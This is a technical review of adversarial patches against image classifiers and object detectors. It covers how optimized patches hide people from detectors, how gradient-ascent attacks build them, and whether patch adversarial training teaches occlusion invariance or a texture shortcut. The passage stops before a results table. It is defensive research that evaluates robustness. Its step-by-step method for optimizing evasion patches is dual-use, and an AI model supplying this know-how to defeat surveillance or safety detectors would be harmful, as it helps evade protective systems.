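# Occlusion Invariance and Texture Shortcuts in Vision Models Trained Against Adversarial Patches

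## Adversarial patches and training against them

An adversarial patch is an image region whose pixels are optimized to make a vision model err. It is plainly visible, and an attacker can print it, stick it on an object or wear it. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the idea with a printed sticker. A standard image classifier labeled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97 percent confidence, but labeled it "toaster" with 99 percent confidence once the sticker was on the table. A common defense is patch adversarial training, which trains the model on images that contain such patches but keep their correct labels. It is not obvious what a model learns from this training.

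Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, optimized a noisy-looking square, about 40 centimeters on a side, that hides a person from a person-detecting camera system when held in front of the body. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, got a similar effect with a much less conspicuous patch. They used a generative model to make it look like a picture of a dog, and printed it on a T-shirt. Their detector found a person in an ordinary shirt every time, but found the wearer of the dog shirt 24 percent of the time in a laboratory and 43 percent of the time on a grass field.

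Suppose an engineer trains a person detector on many images of people carrying noisy patches, until those patches no longer hide anyone. Someone then walks past the camera wearing a shirt with a picture of a dog, optimized to hide them. If the detector has learned to find people from whatever parts remain visible, the picture should hardly matter, but the detector may miss the person if it has instead learned what noisy patches look like.

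### What the models output and how researchers score them

An image classifier assigns a probability to every class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest probability. The usual measure of its performance under attack is robust test error, which *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) defines as the share of test images that the model misclassifies either unaltered or under attack. If a classifier misclassifies 90 of 1,000 unaltered images and patches cause it to misclassify another 310, its robust test error is 40 percent.

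The measured error depends on how hard the attacker tries. Rao and colleagues count an image as an error if any one of 33 runs of the attack succeeds on it. Their patches covered 6.25 percent of each 32-by-32-pixel image and stayed clear of the center, where the object usually is, but still raised an ordinary classifier's error from 9.7 percent to 100 percent.

An object detector also has to report where things are. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, divides the image into a grid and proposes five boxes per cell. Each box has a position, a size, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class, so an attacker has more than one target. The dog shirt is a hiding attack, meaning that it makes a real object vanish from the output. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*,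 distinguish hiding attacks from appearing attacks, which make the detector mistake the patch itself for an object.

Detectors are scored by average precision, which *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes step by step. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box, meaning the area they share divided by the area they cover together, reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 50 percent, the score is called AP50. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and the predicted box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 75/125, or 60 percent, so the box counts. If the predicted box is 50 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 50/150, or about 33 percent, which is below the threshold.

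These verdicts determine precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold a box must meet to count as a prediction. Sweeping that threshold from strict to lenient traces a curve of precision against recall. Average precision is the area under this curve, and a higher value is better for the defender.

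Comparing these numbers across papers requires some care because the papers compute them differently. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, average their scores over overlap thresholds from 50 to 95 percent, which gives lower figures than AP50 for the same detector. Thys and colleagues, and later Hu and colleagues, treat the detector's output on clean images as ground truth, so clean images score 100 percent by construction.

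Some of the damage also occurs without any optimization. When Hu and colleagues put a plain gray rectangle where the patch would go, the average precision of the small detector YOLOv4-tiny fell from 100 to 65 percent. Their optimized dog patch lowered it to 9 percent.

### Pasting a patch into an image

Write x for the image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Write m for the mask, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and u for the content of the patch. Then

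patched image = (1 - m) * x + m * u

where the asterisk multiplies pixel by pixel. Take a row of four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), with the mask (0, 1, 1, 0) and the content 1 and 0 for the two middle pixels. The patched row is (0.2, 1, 0, 0.8). The original 0.4 and 0.6 have gone, and the model can at best guess them from their surroundings. So a patch removes evidence about the scene and also adds a signal of the attacker's choosing. A blank card only removes evidence.

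The attacker can fit u to one image or to many. Rao and colleagues compute image-specific patches, with new content (and, in some versions, a new position) for every image. A T-shirt's print cannot change between video frames, so physical attacks usually need a universal patch, a single u that works on average over many images, positions, sizes and angles. Universal patches are harder to make, and Brown and colleagues note that theirs had to be much larger than an image-specific attack needs to be. With 32-by-32-pixel pictures, for example, an image-specific attack can fool a classifier on most images by changing a single well-chosen pixel.

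Which model the attacker optimized against matters just as much. An attacker fits a re-optimized patch to the model under test, with its defense in place, and a transferred patch to some other model. Hu and colleagues' dog patch, made for YOLOv4-tiny, left the average precision of a different detector, Faster R-CNN, at 60 percent, while the gray rectangle left it at 61.5 percent. Faster R-CNN had no defense, but the patch did little more than cover part of the person because it was made for another model.

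The same thing can happen between two versions of one model. Adversarial training changes a detector's weights, so any patch made before training is a transferred patch afterwards, and its failure is weak evidence of robustness. Bayer and colleagues track this by numbering the rounds. A first-order patch targets the ordinary detector, and a second-order patch targets the detector after training on first-order patches.

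### How an attacker finds the content

The standard method is projected gradient ascent. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse. For a classifier, this is usually the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The model's weights stay frozen, and only the patch changes. Rao and colleagues use a version with the following steps.

1. Fill the patch with random values and choose a place for it.
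2. Paste it into the image, run the model and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient, which tells for each patch pixel whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would raise the loss.
4. Move every patch pixel one small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1. A pixel at 0.97 that moves up by 0.05 lands on 1.02, and clipping returns it to 1. This is the "projection".
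6. Go back to step 2, some tens or hundreds of times, and keep the patch with the highest loss.

The search can get stuck, so careful attackers repeat it from several random starts. Each search begins from noise and adjusts each pixel separately from its neighbors, so nothing makes an unconstrained patch look like a picture of anything.

Hiding a person from a detector works the same way with a different loss. Thys and colleagues tried minimizing the objectness score, the score for the class "person", or the product of the two. Minimizing objectness worked best. At a fixed confidence threshold, the detector kept 26 percent of its detections, compared with 78 percent when they attacked the class score alone and 87 percent when the patch was random noise.

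Hu and colleagues kept the gradient steps but applied them to the input of a generative model, which turns a list of 120 numbers into a 128-by-128 color image. The attack adjusts those 120 numbers instead of the image's 49,152 pixel values. It also keeps each number within a fixed range, since extreme values produce images that no longer look real. These limits greatly restrict which patches the attacker can make, but the resulting patch looks like a dog.

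### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Patch adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. With w for the model's weights, f for the model, y for the correct label and L for the loss, the goal is

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over m and u of L( f( (1 - m) * x + m * u ; w ), y ) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the worst patch for the current weights, and in the outer minimization, the defender adjusts the weights so that even the worst patch does little harm. In practice the two steps alternate. The attack generates patches for a batch of images, and the model then takes an ordinary training step on the resulting batch. Rao and colleagues leave half of each batch without patches so that the model stays accurate on normal images.

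This min-max form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They point out that it is attractive because a small inner maximum means a small loss for every change the attacker may make, not just for the attacks someone has tried. For patches, the maximum runs over all possible contents u, including a picture of a dog, so a model with a truly small inner maximum would withstand that picture too.

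But gradient ascent starts from noise and finds some harmful patches rather than the maximum, and the model trains on those. Whether its robustness extends to patch contents not found in the search has to be tested, and depends partly on how the training patches are generated.

Mądry and colleagues trained against faint noise over the whole image rather than patches. This is called l-infinity adversarial training because the l-infinity norm measures a change by its largest effect on any single pixel value. The attacker may alter every pixel, but each by no more than a small bound, typically 4 or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The attack is again projected gradient ascent, but clipping now keeps each pixel within that bound of its original value.

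Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, present the formulas for training against faint noise and training against patches side by side. The formulas differ only slightly, in that patch training adds a mask and raises the bound on the perturbation, but the two problems are very different for the model. Faint noise leaves the whole object visible but slightly corrupted everywhere, so the model has no particular region to discount, whereas a patch leaves most of the image untouched but may make one part of it useless. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, based a separate attack model on this difference. They argued that adversarial eyeglass frames and stickers on a stop sign have little in common except that both cover part of the object, so they had the attacker place a small rectangle anywhere in the image and fill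 it with any content.

### Fine detail and smoothness

Testing whether a model has learned the look of its training patches requires a way to describe that look. The most common is spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly brightness or color changes across an image. Fine grain is high frequency, and a slow fade from dark to light is low frequency. Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies.

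Total variation is a cruder measure that is easy to compute and easy to put into an attack. For a single row of pixels, it is the sum of the differences between neighbors, ignoring sign. (In two dimensions, each pixel's differences from the neighbor below and the neighbor to the side go together under a square root.)

| Row of four pixels | Differences between neighbors | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
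| Checkerboard: 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Gradual ramp: 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Two blocks: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

All three rows run from black to white, but the checkerboard has three times the total variation of the ramp. It reverses at every step, which is the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold. The two blocks have the same total variation as the ramp despite their sharp edge, so a patch made of large areas of flat color counts as smooth. Total variation also depends on contrast, so a low value suggests low frequency but does not guarantee it. A faint checkerboard of 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 has a total variation of only 0.6, less than the ramp's, though its pattern is as fine as that of the original checkerboard.

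Attackers often add a total variation penalty to their loss to make their patches smoother, as Thys and colleagues and Hu and colleagues did. Even the noisy-looking square that hides a person is therefore somewhat constrained, and how noisy or smooth a patch is depends on the weight of the penalty.

Adversarial content does not have to be fine-grained. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the frequencies of whole-image adversarial noise. Against an ordinary model, the noise was spread about evenly over all frequencies, so it had more fine detail than a photograph. Against a model with whole-image adversarial training, the noise shifted toward low frequencies. The noise in this study was faint, unlike a patch, but the result suggests that an attacker who cannot use fine detail may find another way to fool the model.

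Either occlusion invariance or a texture shortcut could explain why a model withstands the patches it trained on. Occlusion invariance means that the model's decision stays the same whatever covers a region of limited size, so neither the noisy square nor the picture of the dog hides the person. A texture shortcut means that the model's robustness depends on recognizing the typical look of the training patches, so a patch that looks different, such as the picture of the dog, can still hide the person.

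## Ignoring a region versus recognizing a texture

Both explanations are claims about what happens when the patch content u changes. Let F(x) stand for the model's decision on an image x. For a classifier this is the predicted class, and for a detector it is whether the model finds a particular object. Choose a size limit, such as 6 percent of the image. A model is occlusion invariant on x if, for every mask m within that limit and any two contents u and v,

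F( (1 - m) * x + m * u ) = F( (1 - m) * x + m * v )

An occlusion-invariant model makes the same decision for any two contents of the covered region, including gray cards, noise, pictures of dogs and patches that nobody has made yet. The original pixels are also a possible content, and pasting them back leaves the image unchanged. The model therefore makes the same decision on the patched image as on the original.

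Ignoring a region works only if the rest of the image is enough to determine the answer. Suppose a mask covers the left half of a handwritten 8. Filling in that half one way makes an 8 and another way makes a 3, so a model that gives the same answer to both is wrong about one of them. Rao and colleagues kept their patches off the center of the image for a related reason. Patches there lowered accuracy significantly just by covering the object.

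Tolerating lost information is a weaker property than ignoring a region, because it requires only that the model's decision stay the same when the region is blank. A model can have this tolerance and still fail against an optimized patch of the same size. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) used patches covering 2 percent of an image's pixels, none of them on the main object, to make a state-of-the-art classifier output labels of their choosing. Those patches hid almost nothing that mattered, so their content caused the errors.

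Conversely, a detector can ignore the patch's content and still miss the person because the patch hides the torso, which the detector relies on. Testing with a blank patch of the same size in the same place shows how much of the drop in detection comes from this occlusion.

### Splitting the damage

Let S be the model's score, either accuracy or average precision. The total damage from a patch is then the sum of two losses:

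S(clean) - S(patch) = [ S(clean) - S(blank) ] + [ S(blank) - S(patch) ]

The first bracket is the covering loss and the second is the content loss. For Hu and colleagues' dog patch on YOLOv4-tiny, the covering loss was 35 percentage points (from 100 to 65 percent) and the content loss was 56 (from 65 to 9 percent).

A blank patch is not perfectly neutral, since a white one might look like a sign and a black one like a shadow. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) therefore averaged results over eleven shades of gray in *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*. On the small detector YOLOv7-tiny, without any defense, AP50 was 96 percent on clean images, 84 percent with gray patches and 57 percent with optimized ones. Covering part of the image thus lowered AP50 by 12 points, and the optimized content lowered it by another 27.

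Patches also differ in strength, so a raw loss can mislead. A patch that costs a trained model only 5 points may have been harmless to begin with. The retained effect corrects for this by dividing the loss in the trained model by the loss that the same patch u causes in an undefended one:

retained effect = [ S_trained(clean) - S_trained(u) ] / [ S_undefended(clean) - S_undefended(u) ]

If a noisy patch lowers the undefended model's score by 60 points and the trained model's by 12, its retained effect is 0.2. If a picture-like patch lowers those scores by 40 and 36 points, its retained effect is 0.9, and training has hardly helped against it.

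The ratio should be reported with the blank-patch baseline. If training eliminated YOLOv4-tiny's loss from the content of the dog patch but not its loss from being covered, the detector would still lose 35 of the original 91 points, a retained effect of 0.38. Computing the ratio from the content losses alone would give zero, which describes this detector better. Neither version is reliable when the patch barely affects the undefended model, because the denominator is then close to zero.

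### Shortcut learning

The idea of a texture shortcut comes from the wider literature on shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

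As a small demonstration, they also trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. It could also have classified the training images by shape or, because the moons were smaller, by counting white pixels. A test on images with the same layout would not show which rule the network had learned, since all three give the right answer.

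Patch adversarial training has the same problem. The usual test adds patches from the kind of attack used in training to photographs the model has not trained on. A model that discounts any covered region and a model that discounts only regions with a certain look both pass this test. Unlike the token in the X-ray case, which helped to predict the answer itself, the look of a patch carries no information about whether there is a person in the picture. It only indicates which part of the picture to distrust.

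Let t(u) be a score for how closely patch content u resembles the training patches. A model relies on a texture shortcut if it withstands patches with a high t(u) but behaves much like an undefended model against equally harmful patches with a low t(u).

"Texture" here means any cue the model has picked up, not necessarily fine detail. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of five kinds of patch and found little difference in the high frequencies between naturalistic patches and the others. The naturalistic patches still got past most of the tested defenses. These defenses were mostly separate modules that find and remove patches, so the result does not directly apply to patch-trained detectors, but it is a reason not to use a patch's high-frequency content as a measure of t(u).

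Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on data that differ clearly from the training data but still have a well-defined right answer. An image of a person carrying a picture of a dog meets both conditions if all the training patches were noisy. Geirhos and colleagues also advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results equally well. By that standard, robustness to only the training patches is not evidence of occlusion invariance.

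### An example with nine regions

A small calculation shows how the two kinds of model can agree on the training patches and disagree elsewhere. Suppose an image has nine regions, each contributing +1 to the score for the true class, and the model is right if the total is above zero. A clean image scores 9. A patch covering one region changes that region's contribution from +1 to -12, so the undefended model scores 8 - 12 = -4 and misclassifies the image.

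Model A clips every region's contribution to between -2 and 2, so the score with the patch is at least 8 - 2 = 6, even if the patch's content would have contributed -100 without clipping. Model A is therefore occlusion invariant for patches of this size, although it cannot locate the patch.

Model A's invariance keeps it safe only while the patch covers at most two of the nine regions. With k regions covered, the worst possible score is (9 - k) - 2k = 9 - 3k, which is 3 for two regions and 0 for three.

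Model B gives each region a texture score between 0 and 1 and drops any region that scores above 0.5. The training patches have a texture score of 0.9, so Model B drops the covered region and scores 8. If a naturalistic patch is just as harmful but has a texture score of 0.3, Model B keeps the region it covers and scores 8 - 12 = -4, the same as the undefended model. Model B also scores 0 on a clean image of an object with a texture score of 0.9 all over, because it drops all nine regions.

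Both models fit the training patches, but Model B has the larger margin (8 versus 6). Nothing in the training data favors Model A. Whether a real network comes to resemble Model A or Model B depends on how the training patches are made.

Model A resembles a real defense, *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), which limits a patch's influence in much the same way. *PatchGuard* uses a network whose internal features each depend on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few of them, and it masks the features that look corrupted. This gives a provable guarantee. Model B resembles local gradient smoothing, a defense that finds regions with unusually intense pixel variation and smooths them before the image reaches the model. Zheng and colleagues report that an attacker can get around this defense fairly easily by making the patch smooth.

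Real networks do not simply add up separate regions. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto and colleagues (2022) studied networks built on attention, which weighs every part of the image against every other part. They found that a patch can pull the attention of all the other regions toward itself. Patches covering 0.5 percent of the image reduced the accuracy of some vision transformers, a common attention-based design, to as low as zero. In the example, such a patch would contribute -12 and also prevent the other eight regions from contributing +1 each, so clipping the patch's own contribution would not be enough to protect the network.

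### Lower sensitivity everywhere

Training could also make a model less responsive to any small local change, whatever it looks like. Suppose Model C counts the first unit of each region's contribution in full and halves the rest. Clean regions still contribute +1 each. The patch's -12 becomes -1 - 11/2 = -6.5, and the score is 8 - 6.5 = 1.5, so Model C also classifies the patched image correctly.

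Model C has no texture cue, and it handles the naturalistic patch exactly as it handles the training patch. But it is not occlusion invariant either, because a patch can lower its score without limit. A stronger patch that contributes -20 contributes -10.5 after halving, which gives Model C a score of -2.5. Model A still scores 6 against the same patch.

If a trained model withstands patches that look different from one another, that is evidence against a texture shortcut, but lower sensitivity and occlusion invariance could explain the result equally well. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires making the patch stronger without making it larger, for example by allowing more contrast or optimizing for longer.

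### What each explanation predicts

The same arithmetic gives predictions for other contents. The contributions and texture scores below are made up for illustration, apart from those already used. The first six rows cover one region. The last row describes a clean object covered in a harmless fine pattern, such as a person in a tweed coat.

| Content | Contribution | Texture score | Undefended | Model A (invariant) | Model B (texture shortcut) | Model C (less sensitive) |
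|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patch | -12 | 0.9 | -4 | 6 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Blank card | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Random noise | -1 | 0.9 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Real-world occluder, such as a bag | -3 | 0.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Smooth optimized patch | -12 | 0.1 | -4 | 6 | -4 | 1.5 |
| Naturalistic optimized patch | -12 | 0.3 | -4 | 6 | -4 | 1.5 |
| Harmless fine pattern on all nine regions | +1 each | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

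Blank cards, random noise and bags are the easiest contents to test but the least informative, because every model in the table gets them right, including the undefended one. Results on random noise are especially easy to misread. Model B improves on random noise from 7 to 8 because the noise looks like its training patches, so improvement on noisy patches that nobody optimized isn't enough to show robustness to occlusion in general. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, interpret such an improvement as general robustness.

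Smooth and naturalistic patches are far more informative, provided that they harm the undefended model as much as the training patches do. On these patches, Model B makes errors that Models A and C do not. The tweed coat is the opposite test because it looks like a patch but is harmless. It has to cover most of the object, though, because Model B would lose only one point out of nine from a fine pattern on one region, which is probably too small a drop to detect in an experiment.

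The predictions depend on which cue the shortcut relies on. If the cue is more specific than noisiness, such as the colored swirls that some attacks produce, random noise may also have a low texture score. Model B would then treat it just as the undefended model does.

### Making the comparison fair

If a detector trained against adversarial patches withstands noisy patches but misses people who carry naturalistic ones, it may have learned a texture shortcut. Several more ordinary explanations could also account for this result, and a good experiment has to exclude them.

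A change in patch position can raise a classifier's error even when the method of generating the patches stays the same. Rao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on patches that always appeared at the same position. Its robust test error was 3 percent against new patches at that position and 86 percent against patches at random positions. If the second set had also looked different, it would have been easy to blame the patches' appearance for the higher error. Size can also affect the result, because a larger patch hides more of the object and gives the attacker more pixels to work with. Tests of whether a model recognizes patch texture should therefore compare patches of the same size at the same position, and include a blank patch there to measure how much error comes from covering the object.

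Another possibility is that one patch was stronger from the start. If a weaker naturalistic patch contributes -7 instead of -12 in the nine-region example, the undefended model scores 8 - 7 = 1 and is right. Model B also scores 1 and is right, although its defense has done nothing. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing patches that do equal damage to an undefended model, or at least by reporting the retained effect.

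Bayer and colleagues (2024) optimized patches for a ready-made version of YOLOv7-tiny, then trained new detectors of the same design on a large set of crowd photographs. A new detector trained without patches had an AP50 of 84 percent with the optimized patches and 85 percent with gray ones. The content of the patches had lost practically all of its effect when they were transferred to the new detector.

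For this reason the attacker should also re-optimize the patches against the trained model. In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) trained classifiers against patches from a generator network, which kept learning to make new patches as the classifier improved. With patches on 10 percent of the image, one of these classifiers was right 64 percent of the time when the patches targeted the original, undefended classifier, but 41 percent of the time when they targeted the trained one. The undefended classifier was right 4 percent of the time, so the training helped, but considerably less than the transferred patches suggested. With patches on 25 percent of the image, the trained classifier was right 50 percent of the time against transferred patches and 15 percent against patches that targeted it.

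Lee and colleagues found a much larger gap in a detector. Their undefended YOLOv5 model missed 62 percent of objects under attack. After training it missed only 16 percent with the patches used in training, but 59 percent once they re-ran the attack against the trained detector. The improvement against a fresh attack was only 3 percentage points. In average precision, the undefended detector lost 20.7 points to its patches and the trained one lost 16.8 to the re-optimized ones, which is about 81 percent as much. (This is not quite a retained effect, since each detector faced its own patches.)

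That result rules out occlusion invariance for this detector, but it does not establish a texture shortcut. The re-optimized patches came from the same kind of attack as the training patches, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether the two sets looked different. The detector may have memorized 50 particular patches, which would be narrower than recognizing a texture. A test for a texture shortcut would re-optimize noisy and naturalistic patches separately against the trained model, each under its own constraint, and compare how much each type degrades detection.

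### When the attack fails for the wrong reason

Re-optimization is informative only if the attack works properly. Some defenses make the gradient useless to the attacker without eliminating the harmful patches. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference, all designed to resist whole-image attacks. Seven relied on obstructed, or "obfuscated", gradients. Adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

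They describe three ways this happens. A step in the defense may have no usable derivative, for example because it rounds values or applies a hard threshold. The defense may be random, so the gradient from one run does not reliably predict the gradient in the next. Or the calculation may pass through so many stages that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

Model B has the first problem. An attack normally starts from noise, which has a texture score of 0.9, so Model B drops the covered region. A small change to any patch pixel then leaves the model's score at exactly 8. The gradient is therefore zero and the attack cannot improve the patch, even though a patch that would fool the model exists. An experimenter who re-optimized from noise alone could wrongly conclude that Model B was occlusion invariant. Starting from a photograph or a smooth image avoids the problem, because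 Model B keeps the covered region and the gradient is informative.

Athalye and colleagues have a more general remedy for steps without a useful derivative. The attacker runs the model as it is, but computes the gradient as if a similar smooth function had replaced the step. For Model B, the smooth function could be a gate that gradually fades out a region as its texture score passes 0.5. For a random defense, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

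However, a zero gradient does not prove a fault. Model A's gradient is also zero whenever the patch's contribution exceeds the clipping limit, and the attack then fails because no patch content can do more harm.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that gradients are obstructed:

- An attack with a single step does better than one with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the model's gradients do better than attacks with access. For patches, this would include a transferred patch that does more harm than a re-optimized one.
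- The attack does not always succeed even when there is no limit on the change. A patch over the entire image should defeat any model.
- Random guessing finds harmful contents that the gradient attack missed.
- A looser limit, such as a larger patch, does not make the attack more successful.

The trained classifiers in *Vax-a-Net* do not show the second sign in the figures above, since re-optimized patches did more harm than transferred ones. But even the absence of all five signs would not rule out obstruction. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case.

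An attack may also stop too early. When Rao and colleagues attacked one patch-trained classifier, its robust test error was 16 percent after 10 steps, 18 percent after 100 and 57 percent after 1,000. Stopping at 100 steps would have made the classifier look far more robust than it was. If an experimenter runs a long attack with noisy patches but a short one with naturalistic patches, the difference in effort can create or hide a difference in the results.

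Zheng and colleagues attacked patch-removal defenses with full knowledge of how each one worked, and four held up comparatively well. Two of them, Zmask and Jedi, look for properties that harmful patches generally share, such as unusually strong internal activity. Zheng and colleagues explain that an attacker who suppresses these properties also weakens the patch. Obstructed gradients may also explain why the other two, PAD and DIFFender, held up. PAD uses a large segmentation model that is hard to optimize through, and DIFFender relies on a random process, so a better attack might still succeed against them.

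### Looking inside the network

In all of these tests, the explanation is inferred from the model's outputs. Examining the network itself would be more direct. If a model depends on recognizing patches, its internal activity should contain a signal that a patch is present, and removing that signal should remove the robustness.

There is very little work of this kind on patch-trained models. Gittings and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that support a given class, to a photograph of a great white shark with a patch designed to make the classifier answer "wallaby". Grad-CAM strongly highlighted the patch as evidence for a wallaby in the undefended classifier but not in the trained one, where the visible part of the shark supported the correct answer. This shows that the patch had lost its influence in that image, but Models A and B would both produce much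 the same Grad-CAM result. The evidence also comes from a single image with a conspicuous patch.

The detectors of Bayer and colleagues (2024) give a less direct hint. One that had trained on ten different patches reached an AP50 of 84 percent on clean images, 72 percent with gray patches and 95 percent with optimized patches. It found people better with optimized patches than without them, so it cannot have been ignoring the patches' content. Bayer and colleagues suggest that the trained detectors use patches as guidance, which makes sense because the training patches always appeared on people. When they put patches on 5 percent of the people instead of 25 percent, the advantage over clean images shrank from 11 points to 1. This shortcut differs from Model B's because the detector uses the patch as evidence of a person instead of discarding it, but both shortcuts depend on recognizing the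 patch.

More detailed internal studies exist for models without patch training. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier of the network's internal activity, to detect whether an optimized patch was in view. The probe flagged every frame with the optimized patch. When tested on other contents, it also flagged every frame with random noise, but only 6 percent of frames with a white patch and 2 percent with a black one. It flagged 1.5 percent of frames without a patch.

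The probe had therefore learned a signal for noisy-looking content and hardly responded to covering itself. A network can evidently contain such a signal before anyone trains it against patches. To create a texture shortcut, training would only have to connect the signal to something that suppresses the region. A second probe, trained on a picture of a robot gripper, flagged every frame with the gripper but only 20 percent of frames with noise. This suggests that what a probe detects depends heavily on its training examples.

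The unoptimized gripper picture also did more harm than the optimized patch. One robot model completed 54 percent of its tasks under normal conditions, 26 percent when the optimized patch appeared ten times during a task, and 4 percent when the gripper picture appeared ten times. The signal for noisy content would not protect against such a picture.

Horiba and colleagues then used the probe in a defense. They found an internal feature whose activity rose when the patch was present, and partly suppressed it whenever the probe flagged a patch. This defense raised the success rate under the optimized patch from 26 to 32 percent. Suppressing the feature all the time lowered success without any patch from 54 to 35 percent, so the feature also had a role in normal operation. Model B had the same weakness with the tweed coat, because a rule that removes patch-like activity also removes useful activity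 when it is applied at the wrong time.

Work on other kinds of training suggests that a network can become more robust without learning much that is new. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier on either blurred or noisy images. Training on strong blur raised its accuracy on new blurred images from 65 to 75 percent but made little or no difference on noisy ones, and training on noise did not help with blur. The blur-trained classifier's internal features were almost the same as the original's. The images had no patches, and the blur and noise were not optimized to cause errors, but the gains were specific to the corruption used in training, as they would be with a texture shortcut.

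Training can also target internal invariance directly. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) trains the vision component of a robot model so that its internal features for a patched image stay close to the original features for the clean image. The training restarts the patch from scratch at regular intervals to keep the model from adapting to one particular patch. If this worked perfectly whatever the patch contained, no probe on those features could detect a patch. But the training only pulls the features together for the patches it generates, so, like any other patch training, it may not work on unfamiliar patches.

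No one seems to have trained a probe like Horiba and colleagues' on a patch-trained classifier or detector and then suppressed the signal it found. Suppressing the signal is necessary because a network can carry information it never uses. In Model B, disabling the texture score would restore the training patch's -12, and the model would fail. Model A has no texture score to disable, and even if a probe could detect the patch, removing that signal would leave the score at 6.

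## How training patches are made and when a texture shortcut can survive

In the nine-region example, Models A and B both fit the training patches, so a fixed set of patches could not distinguish them. In most patch adversarial training, however, the patches change as the model does. If the model begins to rely on how its training patches look, a new attack may find patches that look different, and the model then trains on those. Whether this happens depends on details such as how many steps the attack runs and what the patch looks like at the start.

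### Defense against Occlusion Attacks

Wu and colleagues call their version of this training Defense against Occlusion Attacks. They applied it to a face classifier for ten people, with images of 224 by 224 pixels, and to a traffic-sign classifier with images of 32 by 32. The rectangle measured 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels on faces (about 10 percent of the image) and 10 by 5 or 7 by 7 on signs (about 5 percent). For each training image, the procedure is:

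1. Slide a plain gray rectangle across the image, 5 pixels at a time for faces and 2 for signs. Compute the loss at every position and keep the position with the highest loss.
2. Fill the rectangle there by projected gradient ascent. A run has between 7 and 50 steps, and shorter runs take larger steps. On the brightness scale from 0 to 255, each of 7 steps changes a pixel value by 32, and each of 50 steps changes it by 4.
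3. Train the classifier on the result, with the correct label.

Step 1 is slow because the classifier has to run once for every position. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss once for the unaltered image and adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle. It then tries the gray rectangle only at the positions with the highest sums (the top 30 for faces and the top 10 for signs).

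If the rectangle doesn't fully replace the original pixels, the classifier gets information that a real sticker would hide. Wu and colleagues limit the change in each pixel value to 127.5, and their gray is also 127.5, so an attack that starts from the gray rectangle can reach every value from 0 to 255 and leaves nothing of the original. If the attack started from the original pixels instead, a white pixel could become no darker than 127.5 and a black one no lighter, so the face would partly show through. The appendix doesn't explicitly state the starting point, but it is probably gray, since the two numbers match. On their code page, Wu and colleagues give the limit as 255, which would allow full replacement from any starting point.

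Starting from gray does not make a patch smooth. After one step of 32, each color value in the rectangle is either 95.5 or 159.5, depending on the sign of its gradient, and the patch is still unconstrained.

The trained classifiers withstood three kinds of attack much better than undefended ones. One attack put adversarial eyeglass frames on faces, covering 6.5 percent of the image. Classifiers with whole-image adversarial training fell below 40 percent accuracy against strong versions of this attack, while Defense against Occlusion Attacks did far better. The table gives accuracy for the other two attacks, using the best settings Wu and colleagues found for each defense.

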